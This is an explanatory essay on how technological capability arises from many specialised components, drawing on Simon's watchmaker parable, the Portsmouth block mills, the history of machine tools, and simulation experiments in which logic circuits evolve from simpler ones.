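# Capability from many specialised components: machines, software and AI systems

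## What it means for capability to come from many parts

Some technological capabilities come from many specialised parts rather than a single device. The parts may work together, or people may use some of them to make and improve others. Powered flight is an example. An engine on a bench can turn a propeller but can't fly, a wing without an engine can only glide, and a rudder by itself does nothing. Joined in the right way, with a pilot, they make a machine that can climb, turn and land.

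How work is divided among the parts also matters. In *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules*, the economist Langlois (2023) attributes the Wright brothers' success to such a division. Many earlier inventors had copied the flapping of birds' wings, but the Wrights used separate systems for propulsion and control. The separation was incomplete at first, because they kept the aeroplane level from side to side by twisting the wing itself. Alexander Graham Bell and others soon replaced wing-twisting with the aileron, a separate hinged surface.

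A component is a part that does an identifiable job in a larger system. A specialised component does one kind of job well and most others badly or not at all. Components pass material, signals or data to each other through an interface, which is an agreed form such as the thread of a bolt or the voltage at a wall socket. A component is also a module if its fixed interface lets engineers change or replace it without redesigning the rest of the system, as with a light bulb. A heart is a component of a body but a poor module, because it is hard to replace.

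A general-purpose device can do many different jobs without being rebuilt. The computer is the standard example, since the same machine can do accounting or play chess depending on the program it runs. But a computer's processor is itself made of specialised circuits, so whether a capability comes from one general device or many specialised parts can depend on whether one is describing the whole machine or its components.

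### Three relations between components

When people say that technology B "depends on" technology A, they can mean different things. A can be a part of B, as a propeller is part of an aeroplane. B can use A while it runs, as an airliner in flight uses a radio beacon on the ground. Or people can use A to make or improve B, as aircraft designers use a wind tunnel.

We can tell these relations apart by considering what happens when something is removed. An aeroplane without its propeller is incomplete. If a navigation beacon is switched off, the aeroplane is still whole, but its crew must navigate by other means. If the wind tunnel is demolished, aeroplanes already in service fly as before, and only the next design suffers. The same kind of object can stand in more than one of these relations. Computers, for instance, are parts of a modern airliner, and designers also use them to draw up its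 successor. But evidence for one relation is often poor evidence for another. For example, a workshop full of specialised tools may make a product with a single moving part.

In the blog post "Fund UberTool?" (November 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), the economist Robin Hanson says that tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use tools of type A when they improve tools of type B. Aiding is narrower than making, since a mould that produces the same part for thirty years makes the part without being used to improve it.

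Tools can aid one another in a circle. If A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, an improvement to any one of them can lead to further improvement in that same tool. Hanson expected a set of tools to improve fastest when the circle is short and its links are strong. He also thought that such bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

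### Hierarchy and the two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) is the classic account of why complicated systems so often consist of parts within parts. Herbert Simon defines a complex system, roughly, as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer what the whole will do. Such systems are often hierarchies, made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems, down to some level that the observer chooses to leave whole. Cells, for example, form tissues, and tissues form organs. Simon expressly counted systems as hierarchies even when no subsystem is subordinate to any other.

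Herbert Simon illustrated the value of stable subassemblies with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

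Suppose each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted by a call each time he adds a part. Tempus must add all 1,000 parts without a call to finish a watch, so his chance on any one attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million (Simon printed 44). Hora needs only ten uninterrupted steps to finish a subassembly, so he completes about nine in ten at the first try (0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904). However, he has 111 assemblies to complete: 100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself.

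Simon combined three ratios. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, he loses about 100 parts' work per interruption compared with Hora's 5, and Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each one of Tempus's. Multiplying 20,000 by 20 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) repeats this figure, but it is about double the correct value. Simon's calculation in effect counts only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and take the full ten. If each step succeeds with probability q, the average number of steps needed to get n successes in a row is (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q). That comes to about 2.32 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora.

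A factor of two hardly matters to the argument. The chance of interruption matters enormously, as the same formula shows:

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus's steps divided by Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.32 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

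If nobody ever rings, Tempus is the quicker man, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make.

The calculation also assumes that the risk of interruption is the same at every step, however large the unfinished piece has grown, and that an interruption destroys everything unfinished and nothing finished. It assumes that the parts go together in a known order, so neither man has to search for it, and that Hora has already found a watch design of equal quality that divides into stable groups of ten. Simon did not take the resulting number seriously. He thought the assumptions were unrealistic for biological evolution and probably understated the advantage of hierarchy by a large factor, because the chance of completing an assembly falls faster with its size than they imply. He concluded that the time a complex form takes to arise depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms lie along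 the way, even where no designer is at work and the parts meet at random.

Simon used a safe to illustrate the case where someone does have to search. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. Similarly, a maker who can test a component separately can improve it without trying every combination of it with the others.

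Langlois suggests that where interruptions are very rare, Tempus might build a more accurate watch than Hora, because he can make fine adjustments between parts that Hora's design rules out. In the 1990s carmakers, impressed by the computer industry, tried to have suppliers build large subsystems that could be joined quickly on shorter assembly lines. The industry soon "abandoned Hora for Tempus", as Langlois puts it, and went back to assembling cars as more nearly single wholes, which let carmakers keep their manufacturing knowledge and better assure quality. Intel knew that it could not fully understand the interactions inside a chip factory, so it dealt with them by copying each successful factory exactly, down to the colour of the bathrooms. For innovation, though, Langlois firmly favours modules, because a maker can swap in a better one and leave the rest alone.

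### Near-decomposability

Few real systems divide as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He gave the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

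Simon stated the general result in two propositions, that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and that its behaviour depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. In the building example, once the temperature has evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building. An engineer working on one part of such a system can ignore most of what happens inside the other parts.

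It is harder to say how common such systems are. Simon thought that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis". He conceded that this impression might partly reflect human limits, since people could largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that have no hierarchy. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption "a little optimistic". He pointed out that connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. If he is right, connections that look negligible may still be important.

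Langlois defines a modular system as one whose groups of components cooperate through a common interface, so a nearly decomposable system need not be modular. Cutting every link between the groups would solve the problem of coordination, he observes, but it would also end their cooperation. He quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who held that each module should hide some design decision from all the others and that its interface should reveal as little as possible about its inner workings. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* instead equates modularity with full decomposability, or almost no interdependence between modules, which is a stricter condition than Simon's near-decomposability.

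### Neural networks, training and language models

Somebody decides what the parts of a watch or an aeroplane will do, but much of modern AI is made differently. A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers using many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The input numbers represent words, pictures or sounds, and the output numbers represent an answer, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Large networks have many billions of weights.

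A training program sets these weights, rather than a programmer choosing them by hand. The weights usually start at random values. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but the job each unit ends up doing emerges from training, and researchers have to find it out afterwards.

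A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it produces a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, so the model can write at length. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is close to a general-purpose device, because a user can get it to translate, write programs or do arithmetic by typing a request. Experiments can test whether it resembles Tempus's watch inside or whether training has produced something like subassemblies that nobody designed.

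### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a factory, a chip, a collection of programs and a group of language models.

1. What can each part do alone? If one part already has the capability, the combination deserves little of the credit.
2. How do the parts connect? They may meet at a fixed interface or only fit the particular neighbours they have, and "connect" may mean parthood, use or aiding.
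3. Who or what arranges them? It could be an engineer, a market, a training process or one of the components themselves.
4. What happens when someone removes or replaces one? A replacement that leaves the rest untouched is the mark of a module. A removal that changes nothing suggests that the part was doing very little.
5. Could one general device do the job, and did it? A general device may be able to do the work and still lose to specialised parts on speed or cost, or it may arrive decades later and displace them.

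## The Portsmouth block mills and the machine tools that followed

Between 1803 and 1805 the Royal Navy installed machinery at Portsmouth Dockyard to make pulley blocks. A block is a wooden case that holds one or more grooved wheels, over which a rope runs. Sailors used blocks to hoist sails and haul guns. A 74-gun warship needed 1,270 of them, according to *Block-Machinery*, an article in a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* from about 1817. The navy had been buying nearly all its blocks from one contractor, Walter Taylor of Southampton, and a fire at his works could have left the fleet without a supply.

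The engineer Marc Isambard Brunel designed the new machines, and the London machine builder Henry Maudslay made them. Samuel Bentham, who was in charge of modernising the dockyards, recommended the scheme and worked closely with both men. *The Portsmouth Block Mills* (Coad and Guillery, 2003) lists about 45 machines. Ten were saws for cutting up logs, 14 made the wooden cases (shells), 13 made the wheels (sheaves) and five finished the iron pins on which the wheels turn. The other three were a large boring machine and two machines for making deadeyes, which are wooden discs with holes for ropes but no wheel. Brunel designed the block-making machines in three sizes, for small, medium and large blocks.

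### One block through the mill

A shell began as an elm log. One saw squared the log, a circular saw cut it into lengths, and a third saw split some of the pieces to the right thickness. Workers then took the pieces to another part of the building, where the boring machine drilled a hole through each one for the pin. It also drilled a hole at right angles to the pin hole for each wheel the block would hold. The machine could only drill, so the slots for the wheels still had to be cut.

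The mortising machine cut the slots with chisels that moved up and down 100 to 130 times a minute. Between strokes, a carriage moved the block forward slightly so that the chisels met fresh wood. The chisels needed the drilled hole as a place to start. When the slot was long enough, a boy raised a handle to stop the machine. If he forgot, the block automatically stopped advancing, and the chisels kept moving without cutting wood.

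Next, a workman slid the block along a table past a circular saw to cut off its four corners. The shaping machine then curved the outside. Workers clamped ten blocks between the rims of two large wheels, which spun them against a cutting tool that followed a curved path. The machine gave all ten a quarter turn after each pass, and the shaping was complete after four passes. A scoring machine cut a shallow groove around the outside for the rope or iron strap that would hold the block in place. Workers then smoothed the surface by hand.

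The sheave was made of lignum vitae, a very hard tropical wood. A circular saw cut a slice from the log, and a crown saw, a tube with teeth around its rim, cut the slice into a disc with a hole in the middle. The coaking machine then carved a recess around the hole, in the shape of three overlapping arcs, for the coak, a metal bearing cast in a foundry. *Block-Machinery* describes a fit so exact that a tap of a hammer fixed the coak in place. A boy held the sheave against a drill to make holes at marks cast into the coak, and a worker put copper pins through the holes and flattened their ends under a powered hammer. Another tool trued the central hole, and a lathe cut the groove for the rope while smoothing both faces.

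The iron pins arrived already forged, and machines at the mill turned and polished them. Workers then put shell, sheave and pin together by hand.

No machine in this sequence could make a block by itself, and most could do nothing useful with a piece that had missed the previous step. They could work in sequence because each one left the wood in a known shape and size, which served as the interface in the sense used earlier. The boring machine's clamp also pressed small marks into the block. Later machines clamped the block at those marks, so every cut was in the right place relative to the first hole. Brunel promised that any sheave of a given size would fit any shell made for that size.

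Workers could also do a machine's job by hand. The French dockyard at Brest had long made blocks with horse-driven machinery, but it had no shaping machine, so its workers shaped the outsides of the shells by hand. At Portsmouth, hand workers assembled the largest shells from several pieces. The machines were therefore modules in at least one respect, because the dockyard could go without one and leave the others unchanged, although it then needed more labour.

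People also carried the work from one machine to the next. Archival research by James Wilson, a historian of operations management, suggests that parts moved through the mill less continuously than they would on a production line. In *Implementing and operating the Portsmouth Block Mill, 1803–1812* (2021), he notes that earlier researchers had looked mainly at the machinery and taken the mill for a production line. In *Management in the Portsmouth Block Mill, 1803-1812*, Wilson examined lists of unfinished stock from 1808 and 1809. They record no shells waiting between the shell-making machines, so he infers that workers took a whole batch through all of those machines within a day, either moving along with it or leapfrogging one another. Sheaves did wait between stages, and these small stocks let one process run faster or slower than its neighbour without leaving anybody short of material.

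### How much of the machinery stood idle

The mill produced 130,475 blocks in 1808, of which Brunel's machines made 125,228 completely. The remaining 5,247 were oversized blocks that probably contained some machine-made parts. Brunel said that the mill could make 700 small, 520 medium and 200 large blocks a day. Wilson points out that this would come to about 440,000 a year. That total implies about 310 working days a year.

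Wilson also worked out how many days each set of machines needed to meet the demand of 1808. Dividing by 310 gives the share of the year in which each set had nothing to do:

| Machine set | Blocks per day | Days' work in 1808 | Share of the year idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 155 | 50% |
| Medium | 520 | 83 | 73% |
| Small | 700 | 92 | 70% |

On average the sets stood idle for nearly two-thirds of the year. Multiplying the days by the daily rates gives about 138,600 blocks, 11 per cent more than the machines completed, so the figures do not quite agree. If the lower number is right, the idle share was slightly above two-thirds. It may have been higher still, because the table counts a whole set as busy on any day it ran, even if there were too few workers to run all its machines at once.

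The three sets together had 330 days' work, only a little more than one working year. A single set that workers could adjust to every size, without losing speed or time, could almost have met the demand of 1808, but the navy paid for three. This is one cost of specialisation. A machine for small blocks cannot help when the dockyard needs large ones, so the navy had to buy a whole set for each range of sizes, even without enough work to keep them all busy.

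However, each machine had to handle many of the more than 200 sorts and sizes of block that the navy used. Workers could move the wheels of the shaping machine closer together or further apart, and could adjust the lathe for sheaves to different diameters. The size ranges of the three sets overlapped. Wilson thinks this was deliberate, because it let managers move some work away from a busy set. Some of the spare capacity also made it easier to expand quickly from peacetime to wartime production, which the old contractor had struggled to do.

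The workers were the general-purpose part of the mill. Earlier historians had assumed one worker for each machine, which would have left most of the workforce idle too. Wilson argues instead that managers moved one small team between the sets, leaving machines idle to keep the workers busy. The investment still paid for itself in four years, according to *Block-Machinery*, which puts the cost of buildings, engine, machinery and interest at about £53,000, Brunel's reward at about £18,000, and savings at £18,000 a year.

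### Did ten men replace 110?

The best-known statement about the mill, which Coad and Guillery report as a claim, is that ten unskilled men replaced 110 skilled blockmakers. *Block-Machinery* gives an early version of the figures. "By calculation", four men with the machinery could complete as many shells as fifty "by the old method", and six could make as many sheaves as sixty. Together, that is ten men doing the work of 110. The article describes the machines' attendants as "common workmen or labourers", but it doesn't say that the 110 were skilled.

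The figure of 110 workers looks like an estimate of how many people the same output would have required by hand. It is probably not a count of people who lost their jobs, because Taylor, the contractor whom the mill displaced, already cut timber and shaped shells with water-powered machinery. The article does not say who produced the figure or how.

The figure of ten workers is more plausible for the stages it covers, which are making the shells and the sheaves. About 125,000 blocks in 310 days is roughly 400 a day, or 100 shells a day for each of four men. The medium machines alone could produce 520 a day. Wilson also puts four workers on shells and six on sheaves.

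But making a block took more people than these ten. Wilson's wage records for 1812 list the men who sawed the elm logs. Edward Chamberlain sawed nearly all year. From mid-July three others generally worked two weeks in every three, and in the last six weeks all four worked full time along with a fifth man. *Block-Machinery* treats the sawing as finished before shell-making begins, so its four shell workers probably don't include the sawyers. It also mentions boys at the mortising machine and the drill, whom a count of "men" may leave out. The ten exclude whoever finished the pins, and there is no sign that they include the people who assembled the blocks, tended the steam engines or repaired the machines. A Mr Burr supervised the whole wood mill. Workers elsewhere cast the coaks and forged the pins.

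Adding all these people to the ten while leaving the 110 unchanged would be unfair, because the old method also needed people to saw logs and forge pins, and the 110 may exclude them too. The clearest omissions are jobs that the machinery created or enlarged, such as tending engines and maintaining machine tools. The claim is best read as a comparison of two stages of the work, in which machines cut the labour by about nine-tenths, rather than as a count of everyone needed to make a block.

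Brunel calculated that the mill could make a 12-inch block for 4 shillings and 5 pence, 36 per cent less than the contract price of 6 shillings and 11 pence. For an 8-inch block the saving was 26 per cent. These savings are much smaller than nine-tenths, partly because the cost of a block also included its timber and metal, and partly because the contractor also used machines.

Estimates of the savings varied, and Brunel had a personal interest in the figure because the navy had agreed to pay him one year's savings as his reward. Wilson (2016), in *Performance-based pay*, credits this arrangement with keeping him at work on the machines after he had designed them. Brunel put the year's savings at £21,174, Bentham calculated £16,621, and Bentham's clerk estimated £12,742.

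### The machines that made the machines

Much of the skill that the ten workers didn't need had gone into building the machines. Maudslay's workshop had lathes for round parts and drilling machines for small holes, but few other machine tools (powered machines that cut or shape solid material, usually metal). His workers made flat surfaces with chisels, files and scrapers. They fitted each nut to its own bolt and numbered the pair to prevent mix-ups, so the machines had many parts that were not interchangeable, even though the sheaves they produced were.

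A lathe spins a piece of material against a cutting tool. On a simple lathe the operator holds the tool by hand, so the accuracy of the work depends on a steady arm. Maudslay clamped the tool in a slide rest, a carriage that moves in a straight line along the machine. In his screw-cutting lathe of about 1800, gears connected the spinning workpiece to a long screw that drove the carriage. The tool therefore advanced the same distance with every turn and cut an even thread. The operator could change the gears to cut a different thread. Such a lathe can make the long screw for another lathe, and if the second lathe is better than the first, this is a case of what Hanson calls aiding.

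The Science Museum Group's *Original coaking machine, installed at Portsmouth* describes the Portsmouth system as a "one off" whose principles British manufacturers and government largely ignored for over fifty years. Machine tools spread much further. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, finds that American firms used almost none in 1820. By 1930 American metalworking firms had about 1,050,000, according to estimates from a trade journal's survey. More than three-quarters of these were of four kinds: some 300,000 lathes, around 200,000 each of grinding and drilling machines, and 120,000 milling machines, which move metal past a rotating cutter.

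### Technological convergence

Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explains why so few kinds of machine could serve so many industries. Rifles and sewing machines have different uses, but factories make both by turning, drilling, milling and grinding metal parts to precise shapes. Their makers also face the same problems, such as how to feed metal to a cutter or keep a bearing from wearing out. Rosenberg used the term "technological convergence" for the way industries that sell unrelated products come to use similar production methods. A solution found in one industry is therefore useful in the others.

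He traced several such transfers. The armoury at Harper's Ferry was using dies to forge metal parts by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up a form of the method in 1856. Albert Pope produced his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Locomotive builders made crankpins on turret lathes that had been developed to make bicycle wheel hubs. When demand for bicycles fell, many bicycle makers turned to cars, and after 1900 the car industry became the machine-tool makers' largest customer.

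Convergence also let firms specialise in machine tools. Before about 1840, American machine builders typically made whatever local customers wanted, because machinery was expensive to transport and no single kind of customer bought enough to support a specialist. Rosenberg links the later rise of more specialised producers to the railways, which lowered freight costs and gave each firm a larger market. Once several industries needed the same milling machine, a firm could also sell it to all of them.

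The records of the Brown and Sharpe Manufacturing Company of Providence, Rhode Island, show this process inside one firm. Its founder, Joseph Brown, tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers, so he made clocks and later precision instruments. In the late 1850s the company won a contract to mass-produce sewing machines, which required better tools.

The turret lathe came to Brown from gunmaking. It carries several cutting tools on a rotating head, so the operator can use each in turn without stopping to change tools. Frederick Howe had developed turret lathes at an armoury in Vermont. During the American Civil War, while running a rifle factory in Providence, he asked Brown to build some for him and for Brown's own sewing-machine work. As Thomson recounts, Brown added a head that turned by itself and later a device that fed in a metal rod while the machine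 kept running. He then sold the improved lathe to other manufacturers.

Howe also noticed that workers were making twist drills, which have spiral grooves, by hand, and he asked Brown to mechanise the job. The result was the universal milling machine, which could do much more than cut grooves and was especially useful in toolrooms, where factories make their own tools. In the 1870s the head of the sewing-machine department persuaded Brown that many other firms would buy a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts. Each of these inventions solved a problem in the company's own work or a customer's, and then found buyers elsewhere. Brown and Sharpe shipped an average of 54 machine tools a year in the 1860s and 904 in the 1890s.

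People also carried the methods to other firms. Thomson identified 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe employees and found that almost 70 per cent left for other companies. They went to 91 known firms, including ten makers of cars and car parts, and three of the employees joined Cadillac. Most of the names come from a list the company drew up for its own history, so ordinary machinists probably moved into such posts much less often. Thomson also cautions against giving the company too much credit. Four of its former employees went to machine-tool firms in Cincinnati, which became a great centre of the industry, but he thinks developments within the city mattered far more.

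### Were the machine tools specialised or general?

A lathe is specialised in the operation it performs, but the parts it makes can go into products as different as rifles and locomotives. Brunel's coaking machine was specialised in both its operation and its product, since it cut one kind of recess in one kind of wheel. "General-purpose device" is still too strong a term for a lathe, because it produces round parts well and flat ones poorly. A workshop could make a great range of things only if it had several kinds of machine tool and people who knew how to use them together.

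On a general lathe the operator chooses the tool, sets the speed and decides the order of the cuts. Brunel built such decisions into his machines at Portsmouth, so a boy could look after the mortising machine. Manufacturers who wanted the advantages of both general and specialised machines could set up a general machine for one job. Brown's formed cutter, for example, was a cheap specialised component for an expensive general machine. Its teeth were shaped to the outline of the finished part, and workers could sharpen them repeatedly without spoiling that outline. A milling machine with this cutter would turn out identical parts all day, and a worker could then fit another cutter to make something else.

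Machine-tool companies developed both general and specialised machines, with no steady move towards either. Brown and Sharpe sold a universal grinding machine for varied work and a plain one for larger-scale production. Its later milling machines became more automatic for long runs of one part, and they also handled more kinds of metal. British engineers who toured American factories in the 1850s thought the general machinery was mostly inferior to England's, but they were impressed by how often the Americans had built special equipment for a single operation. Some of that equipment could do more than one job. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for carving wooden gunstocks could also carve the foot-shaped forms on which shoemakers build shoes, and in 1849 he won a lawsuit against people who had used it that way without his permission.

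The choice depended heavily on how long demand for one product would last. Brunel's machines suited a navy that wanted more than 100,000 blocks a year, and some remained in use into the twentieth century. But they had no use in other trades as that demand shrank, and between 1933 and 1951 the Admiralty gave eight of them to the Science Museum in London.

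## Experiments in which complex circuits grew from simpler ones

Brown and Sharpe developed better machine tools partly because it had sewing machines to make. Historians can't test whether those tools would have appeared without sewing machines. In a computer simulation, however, researchers can remove a simple technology, or the demand for it, and run the simulation as often as they like to see what happens to the complicated ones.

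The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak built a computer simulation to explore Arthur's theory that new technologies are always combinations of existing ones, and that each can become a component of later ones. Their 2004 paper, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, gives radio as an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a steady wave, and both helped to make possible the mixer, which shifts a signal to another frequency. Engineers used these parts to build radio transmitters and receivers.

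### Building circuits from a single gate

The technologies in the simulation were logic circuits, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and produce outputs of 0 or 1. A circuit's truth table lists its output for every possible input. Most runs began with one component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. With enough NAND gates, engineers can build any logic function. For example, a NAND gate with one input fixed at 1 acts as a NOT gate, which reverses the other input. A NAND followed by a NOT makes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

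Arthur and Polak also wrote a list of needs, or functions that a circuit might usefully perform, ranging from NOT to adding two 8-bit numbers (eight binary digits each). At each step the program drew up to 12 components at random and wired them together. When it joined two components, each input of one had a 20 per cent chance of staying open to outside signals. Otherwise the program connected that input to a random output of the other.

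The program kept a new circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier circuit, or if it did the same job as an existing one with fewer basic parts. It then sealed the circuit as a module with fixed inputs and outputs, which later circuits could use as a component. When the program found a version with fewer parts, it replaced the old one wherever it occurred.

The program also kept partial successes. One circuit, TECH-712, got two of the three output digits right when adding 2-bit numbers, and a later combination added parts that corrected the remaining digit.

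Within 250,000 steps, the basic version produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers or test whether they were equal, though no single run produced every circuit on the list. Progress came in bursts. Once a circuit for OR (which outputs 1 if any input is 1) appeared, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. New circuits also made old ones obsolete, along with any parts that only the old ones had used. Small collapses like these were common, and large ones were rare. Arthur and Polak compare this pattern to that of earthquakes, but the collection was never large enough to test the pattern over a wide range of sizes.

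### Why blind search fails

An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, eight for each number, and nine outputs, because the sum may need an extra digit. The inputs can take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different combinations of 0s and 1s. For each combination there are 2⁹, or 512, possible outputs. The number of possible truth tables is therefore 512 multiplied together 65,536 times, which is 2 to the power 9 × 2¹⁶. Only one of those tables is correct addition. The number grows very quickly with the size of the circuit:

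| Circuit | Inputs | Outputs | Possible truth tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Full adder | 3 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2-bit adder | 4 | 3 | about 281 trillion |
| 4-bit adder | 8 | 5 | a number with 386 digits |
| 8-bit adder | 16 | 9 | a number with 177,555 digits |

Random wiring produces some truth tables far more often than others. If each step instead picked a truth table with equal probability, 250,000 steps would have about one chance in a billion of hitting even the 2-bit adder. The 177,555-digit number is a count of truth tables, and many different circuits can share one table. *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, instead describes it as a count of possible circuits, only one of which adds correctly. The difficulty of finding an adder depends on how many of the circuits within reach can add, which can't be worked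 out from the number of tables.

Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026), in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, show that the size of a search space can be a misleading guide to how long a search takes. They simulated networks of 5 to 1,000 NAND gates, changed one connection at a time, and gave partial credit for each correct row of the truth table. The number of possible wirings grows faster than exponentially with the number of gates, but the average number of changes needed to turn a NAND network into an AND network grew only about in proportion to the number of gates, reaching roughly 7,400 at 1,000 gates. These networks had just two inputs and one output, so the result doesn't carry over directly to adders.

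Arthur and Polak have more direct evidence, because they changed the list of needs. They made a short list of functions useful for building adders, including the full adder. A full adder adds three binary digits, two from the numbers and one carried from the previous column, so a chain of them can add longer numbers. With the short list, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder.

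Arthur and Polak then removed only the full adder from the short list of needs. The program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. When the full adder was on the list, the 2-bit adder occasionally appeared first, because partial solutions to one need were also useful for the other. Credit for partial work towards a full adder therefore mattered more than having a finished one. Arthur and Polak don't say how many runs they made without the full adder, so it is hard to tell how reliably its removal blocks progress.

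Intermediate needs also had to be related to the goal. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random truth tables of the same size, the program did worse. It also often failed when the final goal was a random table. Adders suited the method because a large adder repeats the same simple parts.

### The same test with self-copying programs

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) had already run a similar test on evolution in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for space and processor time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic function.

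A program that came to perform one of nine logic functions received extra processor time and so copied itself faster. The reward multiplied its processor time by 2 for the simplest functions and by 32 for the hardest, EQU, which marks the places where two strings of binary digits agree. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They varied which functions earned a reward:

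| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more different programs on average, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for everything.

No single simple function was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two rewards, and at least one population evolved EQU in each. The fall from 46 to 34 per cent was small enough to be due to chance. This result contrasts sharply with the effect of leaving out the full adder, probably because Avida's simpler functions offered many alternative routes to EQU, while Arthur and Polak's short list offered few routes to a 2-bit adder.

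The two systems also reused old work differently. Arthur and Polak's program kept each successful circuit intact and reused it as a component, but evolution in Avida rewrote old instructions for new purposes. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. A simple function can thus lead to a complex one without surviving inside it as a module, whereas the subassemblies of Simon's watchmaker remain intact in the finished watch.

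### Who supplies the stepping stones?

In both experiments, people chose to reward simple functions that help to build harder ones. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009) object in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic* that these "stair step" rewards feed information about the target into the search. They add that a simpler search method can reach Avida's target in far fewer instructions with the same prior knowledge. They advocate intelligent design, the view that some features of living things point to a designer, but one can accept their point about the rewards without accepting that view. Barton and Zuidema (2003), writing as evolutionary biologists in *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, also note that EQU depended on useful steps that the reward system provided.

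Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that are already useful. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a polemical post on The Panda's Thumb blog defending the experiment, adds that the populations rewarded only for EQU were the comparison needed to see whether chance alone could produce EQU.

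This reply succeeds for the question the researchers asked, which was whether useful intermediate steps matter. To answer it, they had to provide those steps in some runs and withhold them in others. The experiments don't show how often nature or an economy provides such steps on the way to a given goal. Arthur and Polak acknowledged part of this gap. They would have liked the needs to come from agents in the artificial world, but used a fixed list to keep the simulation simple. Their short list also relied on their own knowledge of how to build adders.

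In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed the graded rewards from Avida and added parasites. Every function now gave a program the same access to resources. A parasite could infect a program if both performed the same function, and it then took 80 per cent of its host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

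The parasites could still attack through functions that hosts had used earlier, so hosts could escape only by evolving new functions, which were usually harder. When the researchers instead used a fixed mix of parasites from the middle of earlier runs, the hosts evolved less complex functions. The pressure for each further step therefore came largely from another evolving population, although people still chose the nine functions and the rules of infection. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) goes further in one respect, because its model generates its targets by mutation, recombination and selection.

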